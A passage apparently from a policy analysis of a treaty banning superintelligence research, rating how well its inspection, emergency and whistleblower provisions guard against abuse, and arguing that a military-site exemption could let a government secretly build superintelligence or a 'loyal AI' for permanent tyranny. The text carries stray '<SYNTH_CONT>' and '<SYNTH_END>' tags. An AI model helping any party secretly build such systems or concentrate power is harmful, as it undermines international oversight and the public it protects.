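| Can outsiders inspect the enforcers themselves? | Either power can block a challenge inspection, and sites sensitive for national security may get less physical access for foreign inspectors. | Weakly |
| Do the powers lapse unless members renew them? | Emergency changes lapse after 30 days. The agreement itself has no end date. | Mostly no |
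| Can a person or company appeal to a court? | The articles on the council, training and chips include no such right, so it would depend on national courts. | No |
| Are whistleblowers safe? | Governments would protect people who report hidden chips or research. Protection for those who report abuse by inspectors needs spelling out. | Partly |
| Would it take long to turn the system on the public? | Yes for the chip register, but much less for the files on researchers. | Mixed |

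Some of these weaknesses would be easy to fix. Regular votes on the inspection powers, a right of appeal and protection for inspectors who report abuse would not change the training ceiling. The lighter inspection of military and intelligence sites would be much harder to change, because the two governments that want this exemption can also veto changes. The exemption is also the provision that most threatens both aims, since a secret project at one of those sites could produce the superintelligence the ban is meant to prevent, or give one government the loyal AI that a permanent tyranny would need.
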